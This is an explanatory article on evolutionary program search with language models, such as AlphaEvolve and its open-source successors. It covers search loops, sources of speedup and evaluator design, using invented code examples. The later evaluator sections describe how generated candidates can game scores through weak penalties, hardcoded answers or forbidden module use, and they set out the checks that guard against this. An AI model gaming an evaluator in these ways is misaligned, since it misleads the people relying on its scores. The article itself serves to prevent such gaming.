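# Evolving faster programs with language models, and how far the results can be trusted

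## Programs, workloads and evolutionary search

Evolutionary program search uses language models to improve software automatically. A language model rewrites an existing program, a test procedure runs the rewrite and scores it, and the best-scoring rewrites go back to the model to be rewritten again. The result is the highest-scoring program after a hundred rounds or more. Researchers have used the method to look for mathematical constructions, faster code for graphics processors and better scheduling rules for data centres. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) call such a system an evolutionary coding agent. By their definition, it has a task with an executable evaluator, a stock of candidate programs, one or more language models that write changes, and a search procedure that decides which programs feed the next round.

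The search starts from the *base program*, P, which usually was written by a person and already works. A rewritten version is a *variant*, P′, and it remains a *candidate* until the search accepts it. A variant can look very different from its base program. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a 45-line base program that assigns language models to graphics processors in a cluster. One search system had turned it into a variant of 66 lines, and another into one of 456.

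The *workload* is the set of inputs on which the search checks and times programs. An input may be a few whole numbers, such as the numbers of processors and replicas a load balancer has to handle, or a long sequence of read and write operations. Zhou and colleagues use the word for each single input, but the whole set is the more useful unit because a candidate program has to handle all of it. The *evaluator* is the automatic procedure that runs a candidate on the workload, checks its output and returns a *score*, which the search uses to select candidates. In the systems that Zhou and colleagues describe, the workload is fixed, so every candidate runs on the same inputs.

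The evaluator needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which software testers call an *oracle*. The base program P can serve as one if the evaluator runs P and P′ on the same input and compares their outputs. Unit tests, small checks in which a programmer has written down the expected answer, are another common choice. Both kinds of oracle check one input at a time.

The *intended domain* is every input on which the program ought to work, including inputs missing from the workload. It is nearly always far larger than the workload, and often nobody has written it down. Zhou and colleagues found that the limits on valid inputs were implicit in the evaluators and programs, so they built a tool that extracts the input parameters from the evaluator's code and has an AI agent infer which values make sense.

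### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is decades older than language models. *Evolutionary Computing*, an overview by Eiben and Schoenauer (2002), classes it among the generate-and-test methods, which produce a possible solution, measure how good it is and use the result to decide what to try next. Evolutionary methods differ from others of this kind because they work on a population of solutions and can combine parts of two to make a third.

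In each round, the search selects some members of the population as parents, usually favouring those with better scores. It makes children by changing one parent (mutation) or mixing two (recombination). The evaluator gives each child a score, which the older literature calls fitness. The search then selects which parents and children stay in the population for the next round.

Eiben and Schoenauer describe selection and variation as the two forces that drive evolutionary search. Selection pushes the population towards quality and makes its members more alike, while variation introduces novelty and increases diversity. Too much selection soon fills the population with near-copies of one decent solution, and too little leaves the search without direction.

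Genetic programming is evolutionary search over computer programs. Genetic improvement is a branch of it that starts from existing software. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues, 2025) defines genetic improvement as the automatic creation of alternative software versions that are better in some chosen property, such as running time.

The search procedure can be very simple and need not keep a population. Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, first ran a profiler to find the methods in which a Java program spends most of its time. For each of the ten busiest methods, they started a hill climb from the working code. Each step either added a random edit or removed an earlier one, with equal probability. The search then compiled the program, ran the unit tests and kept the change only if the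 tests passed and the program ran faster. Each climb was limited to 100 evaluations.

### When a language model writes the variants

Classical genetic improvement copies, deletes, replaces or swaps randomly chosen statements, and most of the resulting programs fail to compile or fail a test. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains why random edits work so badly on code. A slight change to a neural network's weights shifts its behaviour slightly, but changing one word of a program often alters its behaviour completely. People who improve code also make several changes that depend on one another, which random edits rarely produce.

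Lehman and colleagues tested this on a small function that adds four bits and returns the sum modulo two. They planted up to five bugs in it, four misnamed variables and a modulus of three instead of two, and looked for a single mutation that repaired them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts repaired all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, small even for its time, could repair all five in a single step. It had learned what sensible changes look like from programmers' edits to files on GitHub and the messages describing them. Training on the messages also gave the researchers a new kind of control, since they could tell the model in ordinary words what sort of change to make.

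Early results on real software were more mixed. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to edit JCodec, a Java video library. With the best of three prompts, 292 of 1,000 edits passed the unit tests, compared with 166 for the more successful kind of random edit. With the least detailed prompt, none passed, mostly because the replies did not parse as Java. The largest speed-up, 508 milliseconds, came from random edits, while the model's best was 395 milliseconds.

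The same group's 2025 experiment, with five Java projects and three models, reversed that last finding, as a model's edit gave the largest speed-up on every project. An average of 77% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits passed the tests, compared with 12% of random statement edits and only 7% of edits by the smallest model. In *Large Language Model based Code Completion is an Effective Genetic Improvement Mutation*, Wang, Hanna and Petke masked pieces of code and had a model fill the gaps. This found more time-saving edits than random replacement did on all five projects, and the best edit on four of them.

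These pass rates somewhat overstate the models' usefulness. Some of the suggestions in the 2025 experiment were identical to the code they were meant to replace, and others changed only the comments, so they passed every test without making the program faster. Often fewer than half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits were distinct. The model was also slow. On one project, the run with 1,000 random edits took 818 seconds, while the run with the model's edits took 6,449. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because the models' training data provides a simple explanation for it.

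It is less clear how much evolutionary search still contributes once a capable model writes the edits. Even-Mendoza and colleagues argue that the model contributes edits that take account of what the code means, while the search provides feedback and a goal. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the search adds much. Gideoni and colleagues gave an evolutionary system and two much simpler procedures the same 20-dollar budget on nine mathematical problems. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat the evolutionary system on four of the nine. Showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without error, whatever their scores, did so on six. They ran the evolutionary system only once per problem, and none of the problems was about making code faster,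 so the result may not carry over. But Pelleriti and colleagues also found waste inside evolutionary runs. In the median of 121 runs, about 30% of the lines that models added exactly matched lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted.

Even the simple procedures rely on an evaluator to pick the winner. They rely on it more when a model writes plausible code, because more candidates compile, and only running them on the workload can then reveal errors.

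### An invented example: counting distinct values

The following case is an illustration, not a result from any experiment. A program has to count how many different whole numbers occur in a list. The base program puts them into a set, a collection that holds each value only once, and returns the size of the set:

```python
def count_distinct(values):        # base program P
    return len(set(values))
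```

The intended domain is all lists of whole numbers, including negative and very large ones. The workload is 100 lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The evaluator runs both programs on each list, compares the answers (so P is the oracle) and times the candidate. A language model proposes this variant:

```python
def count_distinct(values):        # variant P'
    seen = [False] * 1000
    count = 0
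    for v in values:
        if not seen[v]:
            seen[v] = True
            count += 1
    return count
```

The variant sets up a Python list of 1,000 flags, all False. For each value v, it checks the flag at position v. If the flag is False, the value is new, so the variant sets the flag to True and adds one to the count. Assume this is faster than P on the workload. (A real timing might well show that it is slower, since Python's own sets are fast, but the points below don't depend on this.) The variant gives the right answer on all 100 lists, and the search accepts it.

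When run on the list [1000], it stops at the lookup `seen[1000]` with an IndexError, which Python's *Built-in Exceptions* lists as the error for a subscript out of range. Python numbers positions from 0, so the 1,000 flags occupy positions 0 to 999. The base program returns 1 for the same list.

The list [-1, 999] causes a less obvious failure. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list. Under the rule in Python's *2.1.5 Sequence Types*, a negative index i means the length of the list plus i, so with 1,000 flags, position -1 is position 999.

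| Value of v | Position that Python looks up | Flag found there | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1000 - 1 = 999 | False | 1 |
| 999 | 999 | True | 1 |

The two values share a flag, which is already True when the loop reaches 999. The variant therefore skips 999, although it has not processed that value before, and returns 1 without an error message. The base program returns the correct answer, 2.

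Negative numbers do not always cause errors, either. The variant correctly returns 1 for [-1] and 2 for [-1, 5]. If every value lies between -1000 and 999, the count is wrong only when two values in the list differ by exactly 1,000. Someone who suspected a problem and tried a few short lists with negative numbers could easily see only correct answers.

Whether the variant is better than the base program depends on the lists a user gives it. By assumption, it is faster on the workload, and a user whose lists only ever hold numbers from 0 to 999 loses nothing by switching to it. A user with negative numbers, however, may get a wrong count and never find out. The variant passed all 100 tests, but none of the 100 lists contained a value that could have triggered either failure, so the passes don't show whether it handles such values correctly.

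## How the search loop makes a program faster

To turn a base program into a variant like that one, a search system must decide which code the model may change, what the model reads and which results to keep. Several systems make these decisions in much the same way as AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind, 2025). The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, explains the design.

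### One turn of the loop

The user supplies a base program and an evaluator, written as a function named `evaluate`, and AlphaEvolve tries to make the returned scores as large as possible. Comments in the code mark where each block open to change begins and ends. For the counting program from the previous section, the file might look like this:

```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def count_distinct(values):
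    return len(set(values))
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():
    ...    # run the 100 lists, compare the answers, return the speed
```

AlphaEvolve rewrites only the code between the markers. The rest is a frame that connects this code to `evaluate`. The base program has to be complete, but it can be crude, and functions that just return a constant will do. The loop then works as follows:

```
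store the base program and its scores in the database
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a parent and a few example programs from the database
    write a prompt with the task, the programs and their scores
    ask a language model for an edit to the parent
    apply the edit to get a child program
    run the child in the evaluator to get its scores
    store the child and its scores in the database
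return the program with the best score
```

The example programs are meant to give the model ideas. Users can add background to the prompt, such as equations or whole papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the code trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program that classified 79.6% of images correctly, the current one, which reached 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. The reply describes the network as too small, adds layers to it and replaces the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

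The model returns its edit as a *diff*, a list of changes to the existing text. Each change contains a piece of code copied exactly from the parent and the new code that replaces it. In the counting example, the body of the variant would replace `return len(set(values))`. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model return the whole block instead.

The 2025 system used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast, so it produced many candidates, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. Newer models have since replaced both. The commercial version can still combine two models, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists Gemini 4 Argon as the default for searches that start on or after 26 October 2026.

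The evaluator then runs the child on the workload. It can start with a small, easy test and drop candidates that do badly, which saves a lot of time when a full evaluation takes hours. In the commercial version, the evaluator returns scores with optional notes in plain language, for instance that a program has become 3% slower on a large dataset. The notes help the model with later edits. The service always maximises scores, so a user who wants a shorter running time has to submit it as a negative number. A program that takes 12.45 milliseconds scores -12.45, and one that takes 10 milliseconds scores higher, at -10.

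An evaluator can also return several scores, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often improves the result even when the user cares about only one. They suspect that programs which excel on different measures also differ in structure, so the model gets more varied examples. Google Cloud's version can choose parents from the *Pareto frontier*, the programs that no other program beats on one score without doing worse on another.

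Finally, the child and its scores go into the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a stricter rule, where only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database. AlphaEvolve runs many turns of the loop at once, so the models can keep writing while slow evaluations finish.

### Islands and MAP-Elites

If the database always returned the highest-scoring program, the loop would be a hill climb from a single point. Novikov and colleagues say that their database combines ideas from two older methods of keeping a population varied, island models and MAP-Elites, but they don't give an exact procedure. Papers on later systems describe their procedures more explicitly.

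An *island* is a separate population whose candidates compete only with each other. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system of the same name, from the company Sakana AI, in which all islands start from the same base program and then evolve in parallel. Suppose that in the counting search, one island produces programs that use the list of flags, while another produces programs that sort the input and count how often the value changes. Both approaches continue because they are on separate islands. In a single population, the flag versions might score higher at first and push out the sorting versions before anyone knew how fast those could become.

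In migration, island systems occasionally copy programs between islands so that a good idea on one can help another. Systems differ in which programs they copy. ShinkaEvolve excludes each island's best program from migration to keep the islands different. AdaEvolve (*AdaEvolve*, 2026) arranges its islands in a ring and regularly copies each island's best programs to the next one. This spreads good code sooner but makes the islands more alike.

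*MAP-Elites* keeps a population varied. It sorts programs into a grid by traits other than score, such as length and complexity, and keeps only the best program in each cell. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives every island a grid with ten divisions per trait, so two traits would make 100 cells.

In the counting example, suppose that length is the only trait and each cell covers a range of five line counts. The base program has two lines and the flag variant has eight, so they occupy different cells and both survive, whichever is faster. A new seven-line candidate belongs in the flag variant's cell and replaces that variant only if the candidate scores higher. The base program stays in the database, so it can become a parent again if the flag variants stop improving.

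However, the grid protects only the differences its traits measure. An eight-line sorting program would have to compete with the flag variant, even though the two work in entirely different ways.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve's successors

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Like AlphaEvolve, FunSearch used a language model, an automatic evaluator and a growing store of programs, but it evolved only a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. According to Novikov and colleagues, it needed millions of model replies and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve can work on files with hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of replies, and produces better results with stronger models.

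Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code. OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma published in 2025, is an open-source implementation of the same design, with islands, migration and a prompt sampler. Researchers often use it as a baseline. According to *AdaEvolve*, OpenEvolve's main weakness is that the user must fix the settings in advance. By default, it spends 30% of its turns exploring and 70% refining good programs, whether or not the search is making progress. On one geometry problem, a person had to stop it after 100 turns and restart it with different settings to get a good result.

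ShinkaEvolve tries to get more out of each evaluation, and it changes three parts of the loop. One is the choice of parent. It can rank the n programs on an island from best (rank 1) to worst and choose the program with rank r with probability

p(r) = r^(-α) / (1^(-α) + 2^(-α) + ... + n^(-α)).

α controls how strongly the choice of parent favours better programs. With three programs and α = 1, the best has about a 55% chance of being chosen, the second 27% and the third 18%. With α = 0 the chances are equal, and with a very large α the best program is almost always chosen. Another option also favours programs with few children, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same parent.

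ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid testing near-copies. It converts each new program into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this list with those of programs already on the island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. ShinkaEvolve also shifts its requests towards the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements over the parent program.

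Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on a standard problem, placing 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It beat AlphaEvolve's result with about 150 candidates, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. The advantage seems to depend on the language model, though. *AdaEvolve* reports a comparison that gave each system three runs of 100 turns. With Gemini 3 Pro, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.622 and OpenEvolve 2.541, but with GPT-5, OpenEvolve did better, averaging 2.531 to ShinkaEvolve's 2.464.

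AdaEvolve itself changes how the search divides its effort while it runs. For each island, it keeps a running average G of the squared relative improvements in the island's best score. It then explores with probability

I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G),

leaving out a tiny constant under the root. When an island stops improving, G falls towards zero and the probability rises towards 0.7. During a productive phase, the system explores less and refines good programs more.

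Under this formula, ordinary progress lowers I only slightly. If an island improved its best score by 10% on every turn, G would settle at 0.01 and I at about 0.65, close to its maximum. In the experiments, AdaEvolve performed worse when a fixed probability of 0.3 replaced the formula, but some of that difference could come from exploring less often rather than from the lack of adaptation.

AdaEvolve also gives more turns to islands that make useful progress. It measures each gain against the best score on any island. If one island improves from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5, the first gets more turns, even though the second improved by a larger percentage. When every island stalls, AdaEvolve creates a new one. It can also ask a model to study the failed attempts and suggest a different approach, such as dynamic programming instead of a greedy method. In tests that switched off one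 component at a time, removing this advice hurt performance most. The average circle-packing score fell from 2.629 to 2.521 without it.

By its developers' own figures, AdaEvolve averaged 61.3 points on 172 computer science problems with 50 model calls each, compared with 50.8 for OpenEvolve and 47.8 for ShinkaEvolve.

Engram makes a larger change, since it keeps no population of programs. Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* that the usual loop discards programs too readily. A person redesigning a system may accept a worse result for a while, or run a slow version to learn which parts take the most time. A search that selects by score tends to drop such programs, and the next model call doesn't include the reason for trying them.

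Engram therefore uses a series of agents, language models that can run commands, edit files and decide what to do next. An agent forms a hypothesis, writes a program, tests it and studies the results, repeating this until it decides to stop. It then saves its code, logs and results in an archive and adds a summary, including the approaches that failed, to a shared digest. The next agent starts with an empty context (the text that a model has in front of it) and reads the digest. Starting fresh avoids the decline in quality that often comes with very long contexts. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) uses a similar archive for code that runs on graphics processors. It logs failed attempts but adds only correct programs to its tree of candidates.

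Karimi and colleagues tested Engram on writing a program that plans the cheapest way to copy data between cloud regions. Over ten runs of 100 evaluations each, its best plans cost $662 on average, less than those of any evolutionary system they tried. All the systems in this comparison had received a hint to treat the task as a mathematical optimisation problem and then approximate it. Engram's best plan in any setting cost $622, slightly less than the $626 of the best method designed by people. However, AdaEvolve also averaged $662 on this benchmark, over three runs with a different model, so it isn't clear that Engram's lower cost came from giving up the population.

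### Where the speed comes from

The search loop selects which programs to keep, but any gain in speed comes from a change in the code. The short examples below, invented for illustration, show five common sources of speedup.

**A better algorithm** needs fewer steps for the same task. These two functions check whether a list of whole numbers contains a duplicate:

```python
def has_duplicate(values):                 # before
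    for i in range(len(values)):
        for j in range(i):
            if values[i] == values[j]:
                return True
    return False

def has_duplicate(values):                 # after
    return len(set(values)) < len(values)
```

For 10,000 different values, the old version makes 49,995,000 comparisons, while the new one adds 10,000 values to a set. But if the first two values are equal, the old version stops after one comparison, while the new one still goes through the whole list. So which version is faster depends on the workload.

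**Tuned parameters** leave the algorithm alone and change its settings. A program that multiplies large matrices usually works on one small block, or tile, at a time:

```python
TILE = 32      # before
TILE = 128     # after
```

With larger tiles, the processor loads the same data less often. But tiles that are too large don't fit into its fast memory, and the program slows down. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

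**Reuse of stored results** avoids doing the same calculation twice:

```python
def total_cost(trips):                     # before
    return sum(route_cost(a, b) for a, b in trips)

def total_cost(trips):                     # after
    known = {}
    total = 0
    for a, b in trips:
        if (a, b) not in known:
            known[a, b] = route_cost(a, b)
        total += known[a, b]
    return total
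```

The new version helps if `route_cost` is slow and the same trips occur repeatedly. If every trip is different, it only adds work. It also relies on `route_cost` giving the same answer each time for the same trip, so it could return a wrong total if prices changed during the calculation.

**A better fit to the hardware** does the same work in an order that suits the machine. Both of these C fragments add up a square table:

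```c
for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)                // before: down each column
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += a[i][j];

for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)                // after: along each row
    for (int j = 0; j < n; j++)
        sum += a[i][j];
```

C stores the entries of a row next to each other, and a processor fetches neighbouring entries from memory together. The new version uses all the entries it has fetched before it moves on, while the old one jumps to a different row at every step. Both versions give the same total for whole numbers, as long as it fits the variable, but totals of decimal fractions can differ slightly because the computer rounds after each addition and the order has changed.

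**Dropped generality** saves work by no longer handling some inputs. The flag list in the counting example gained its speed partly in this way. Here is a case in C:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)                // before
    sum += a[i];

for (int i = 0; i < n; i += 4)             // after
    sum += a[i] + a[i+1] + a[i+2] + a[i+3];
```

The new loop handles four numbers per pass, so it checks only a quarter as often whether it has finished. But if n is 10, the third pass reads positions 8 to 11, although the array ends at position 9. The program may crash or add whatever is in memory past the end of the array. An extra loop for the leftover numbers would fix this while adding little running time. But if the length of every array in the workload is divisible by four, the version without the extra loop gets the right answers and may well be slightly faster, so the search does not favor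 the safer version.

Tuning seems to take up much of the effort. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the edits from their 121 runs into nine types, and parameter tuning was the most common. Edits that made the code more efficient or changed its overall structure were rarer, but each was more likely to raise the score. The researchers also took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their parameters with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 they compared with the final result of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. The experiment used mathematical problems, which are usually scored on the quality of a solution, so it can't show how much tuning contributes to running speed.

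### What AlphaEvolve achieved at Google

Novikov and colleagues report three main results from Google's own computers. They tested each on something quite different.

| Result | What AlphaEvolve changed | What the researchers measured it on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of computing resources recovered | A rule for assigning jobs to machines | A simulator, newer data kept out of the search, then all of Google's data centres |
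| 23% average speed-up | A rule for choosing tile sizes | Real input shapes on Google's own chips, with half kept out of the search |
| 32% speed-up | Low-level code for an attention kernel | One configuration of one model on graphics processors |

The 0.7% comes from Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, and no further job can then use them. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that helps Borg rank the machines that could take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score of the machine is

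-(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when c and m are equal. The function therefore prefers machines where the job uses the two resources in proportion and leaves plenty of both.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.25 and the score is -2.5. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, c is 0.5, m is 0.125 and the score is -4.875. The second machine would be left with 56 gigabytes but only 2 processors, so much of its memory might go unused.

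During the search, the evaluator simulated data centres from historical records. The researchers then tested the function on more recent data that the search had not used, and measured its effect in operation across all data centres. By May 2025, Google had used the function for over a year. These tests and its use in operation make it the best supported of the three results, although the evidence comes only from Google. The function increases capacity by fitting more jobs on the same machines, but it doesn't make the jobs run faster. It can't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable.

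The 23% speedup is for a *kernel*, a small program that runs one operation in parallel on a specialised chip. This one multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks a tile size for each matrix shape and left the multiplication unchanged. The researchers collected shapes from actual users, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half to check whether the rule worked more generally. On average, the kernels ran 23% faster than with the rule Google's experts had written. This average covers all the kernels, so it doesn't show whether the gain was smaller on the shapes kept out of the search.

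Total training time fell by about 1%, which suggests that this kernel had accounted for only around a twentieth of it. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days instead of several months of engineering work, while Google DeepMind says it replaced weeks of work.

The 32% applies to FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates the parts of a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised, for one configuration of a heavily used model. It also made preparing the inputs and processing the outputs 15% faster. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The speed-up, which the announcement describes as "up to" 32.5%, could still differ for other models or chips.

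Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release on 9 July 2026. The post includes statements from early customers, such as the payments company Klarna, which said it had doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after searching through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. These statements are advertising, and the post gives few details of how the customers measured their gains. Google supplies the models, the program database and the software that writes the prompts. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* states that customers have to design and write the evaluator themselves.

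## What the evaluator checks before it keeps a variant

Customers write the evaluator, so they decide what counts as a working program. AlphaEvolve only sends out candidates and receives scores, so the evaluator can run on a laptop, a private cluster or a supercomputer, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* requires that code compute every score without human involvement. The search will therefore ignore anything a careful reader would notice in a candidate unless the evaluator checks for it automatically.

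### From source code to a score

This is a simplified evaluator for the counting program:

```python
def evaluate(source):
    candidate = build(source)                  # does it compile?
    if candidate is None:
        return -1e12
    for values in lists:                       # are the answers right?
        if candidate(values) != base_program(values):
            return -1e12
    run_all(candidate, lists)                  # warm-up, result ignored
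    times = [run_all(candidate, lists) for _ in range(5)]
    return -min(times)                         # the score
```

`run_all` runs the candidate on all 100 lists and returns the time in milliseconds. Real evaluators are longer but usually follow the same order. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the work into validation, verification and evaluation.

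During **validation**, the evaluator checks that the candidate compiles and contains no security violations before its main logic runs. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* adds checks for code quality and compliance with company policy. Some checks also protect the evaluator from the candidate. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends rejecting Python code that uses `eval`, `getattr`, or the `sys` or `os` modules, and confirming that the text outside the evolve markers hasn't changed.

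During **verification**, the evaluator runs the candidate in an isolated environment and checks its results with unit tests or against the base program's results. Google Cloud also suggests running the candidate twice on the same input, since different answers would show that it relies on chance.

The evaluator cannot check some programs by comparing their output with the base program's. A new scheduling rule, for example, is supposed to produce different schedules, so the evaluator has to check a property that every valid schedule shares. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, give two examples of such properties: a load balancer must schedule every task, and a router must forward every packet. They argue that these checks make performance problems in computer systems well suited to automated search, but concede that equivalence can be much harder to establish in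 other cases. No general method can decide whether an arbitrarily changed database query plan still gives the same results as the original.

Programs that calculate with decimal fractions need a **numerical tolerance**. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. An exact comparison would reject a candidate that had only changed the order of the additions. Evaluators therefore usually accept a result x′ if it is close enough to the base program's result x, for instance if

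|x′ - x| ≤ a + r|x|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. With a = 0.01 and r = 0, the evaluator accepts both of the sums above. But if the correct results on the workload all lie between -0.01 and 0.01, it also accepts a candidate that always returns zero. The tolerance has to suit the size of the outputs, and tests of GPU kernels have gone wrong on this point.

The evaluator then times the candidate. Google Cloud recommends doing this after a warm-up, on the hardware where the program will run, and taking the best of several runs to reduce noise. Noise and the choice of baseline can still distort a reported speed-up. A candidate that finishes within microseconds is suspect because it probably already contains the answers.

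Finally, the evaluator turns the measurements into a **score**. If several measurements matter, the user can combine them in a weighted sum or return them separately. Google Cloud advises returning no more than three to five separate scores. With more, nearly every program sits on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other program beats it on every score, so the scores no longer guide the search.

### Cheap checks first

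A *cascade* runs the quick checks first and the slow ones only on candidates that pass. Suppose a quick test takes 10 seconds and the full evaluation takes 10 minutes, about the longest Google Cloud recommends. Evaluating 1,000 candidates in full would take about 167 hours of computing. If the quick test eliminates 700 of them, the total falls to about 53 hours.

A cascade can also make the tests more realistic at each stage. Cheng and colleagues propose starting with a rough formula for a program's cost, then using increasingly detailed simulators, and finishing on the real system. Most searches of the kind they describe test candidates only in a simulator, because the real system's code is often too large for a language model's context and running it can be orders of magnitude slower than simulating it. A candidate's score then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the relevant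 behaviour.

How many good programs a cascade misses depends on what its early stages measure. A quick correctness test on part of the workload rejects only candidates that the full test would also reject, but a quick speed test can reject good ones. A method that needs some preparation may be slower on short lists but much faster on long ones. If the first stage uses only short lists, the cascade can reject that method before testing it on long ones.

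### Gates and penalties

An evaluator can respond to a wrong answer in two ways. A *hard gate* rejects the candidate, however fast it is. A *penalty* lowers its score but lets it compete. Take the score

-t - w × f,

where t is the running time in milliseconds, f the share of tests that the candidate fails and w the weight of the penalty.

| Candidate | Time | Tests failed | Score with w = 20 | Score with w = 100 |
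|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ms | 0 of 10 | -10 | -10 |
| B | 4 ms | 2 of 10 | -4 - 4 = -8 | -4 - 20 = -24 |

With a weight of 20, B wins although it gets a fifth of the tests wrong. A wrong candidate beats a correct one whenever the time it saves exceeds w × f, so A wins here only if the weight is above 30. The required weight rises as failures become rarer. If B failed only 1 test in 100, a weight of 100 would penalize it by only 1 point, and A would win only with a weight above 600. A weak penalty is therefore most likely to let through errors on unusual inputs, which a person is also least likely to notice.

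Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve may learn to ignore a constraint if the penalty for violating it is too small. It recommends raising the penalty's weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid whatever their score.

Google's pages give conflicting advice on whether correctness should be a hard gate or a soft penalty. *Quantify the optimization target* says to keep it as a hard gate and calls this the main defence against candidates that game the score. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends treating even hard constraints as soft penalties. A program that passes four out of five tests should get 0.8 for correctness, so that the search can use the fact that it is closer to working than one that passes none. If the evaluator returns `None` instead, AlphaEvolve ignores the program and loses that information.

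An evaluator can give partial credit for passing some tests but count speed only for candidates that pass all of them. Google Cloud's architecture page describes a similar flow, in which only correct programs reach the performance tests. Every correct program must then score higher than every failed one. If correct programs score their negative running time in milliseconds and failed ones score -10,000, a correct program that takes 11 seconds ranks below one that doesn't compile. A failure score of -10¹² avoids this. Returning speed and correctness as separate scores can also favor incorrect programs. AlphaEvolve's database keeps the best program for each score, so the fastest program could be kept as a parent despite its wrong answers, unless the evaluator gives it a failure score for speed too.

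The hard gate seems better than partial credit for making an existing program faster. Partial credit helps a search reach its first working program, but here the base program already works. An experiment with the CodeEvolve system, described below, weakly supports this.

### The same inputs for every candidate

Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the counting evaluator generates its 100 lists from a fixed seed, every candidate gets the same lists, so none can score better by getting easier ones. But the lists are chosen at random only once, so even after 5,000 candidates, the evaluator has tested them on only 100 lists.

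Testing every candidate on new lists would cover more of the intended domain, but the scores would be harder to compare. Google instead keeps the workload fixed and validates the winners on held-out data after the experiment. So during the search, nothing favours a program that also works on other inputs. The held-out workload can reveal a bad winner, but only after the search has used its budget on variants of that winner's ancestors.

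The held-out inputs also have to differ from the workload in ways that can expose a variant's errors. The flag variant of the counting program would pass any number of additional lists if they contained only numbers from 0 to 999.

Cheng and colleagues recommend making the workload broader. Their list of common failures, based on a language model's judgments of 420 search records, includes overfitting and evaluator exploitation. They advise using diverse test sets that cover edge cases to reduce overfitting. In one of their case studies, a search that used a single pattern of machine availability produced a program that did worse on other patterns. They also suggest combining several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding tests designed to break the candidates, to make the evaluator harder to exploit. They conclude that the quality of the evaluator limits the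 quality of what this kind of search can produce.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They wanted fewer classification errors rather than more speed, but they had the same problems with the evaluator. Their routine was to do a small run, compare the score that AlphaEvolve had optimised with held-out metrics, work out why the held-out results lagged behind, repair the evaluator and then start a larger run.

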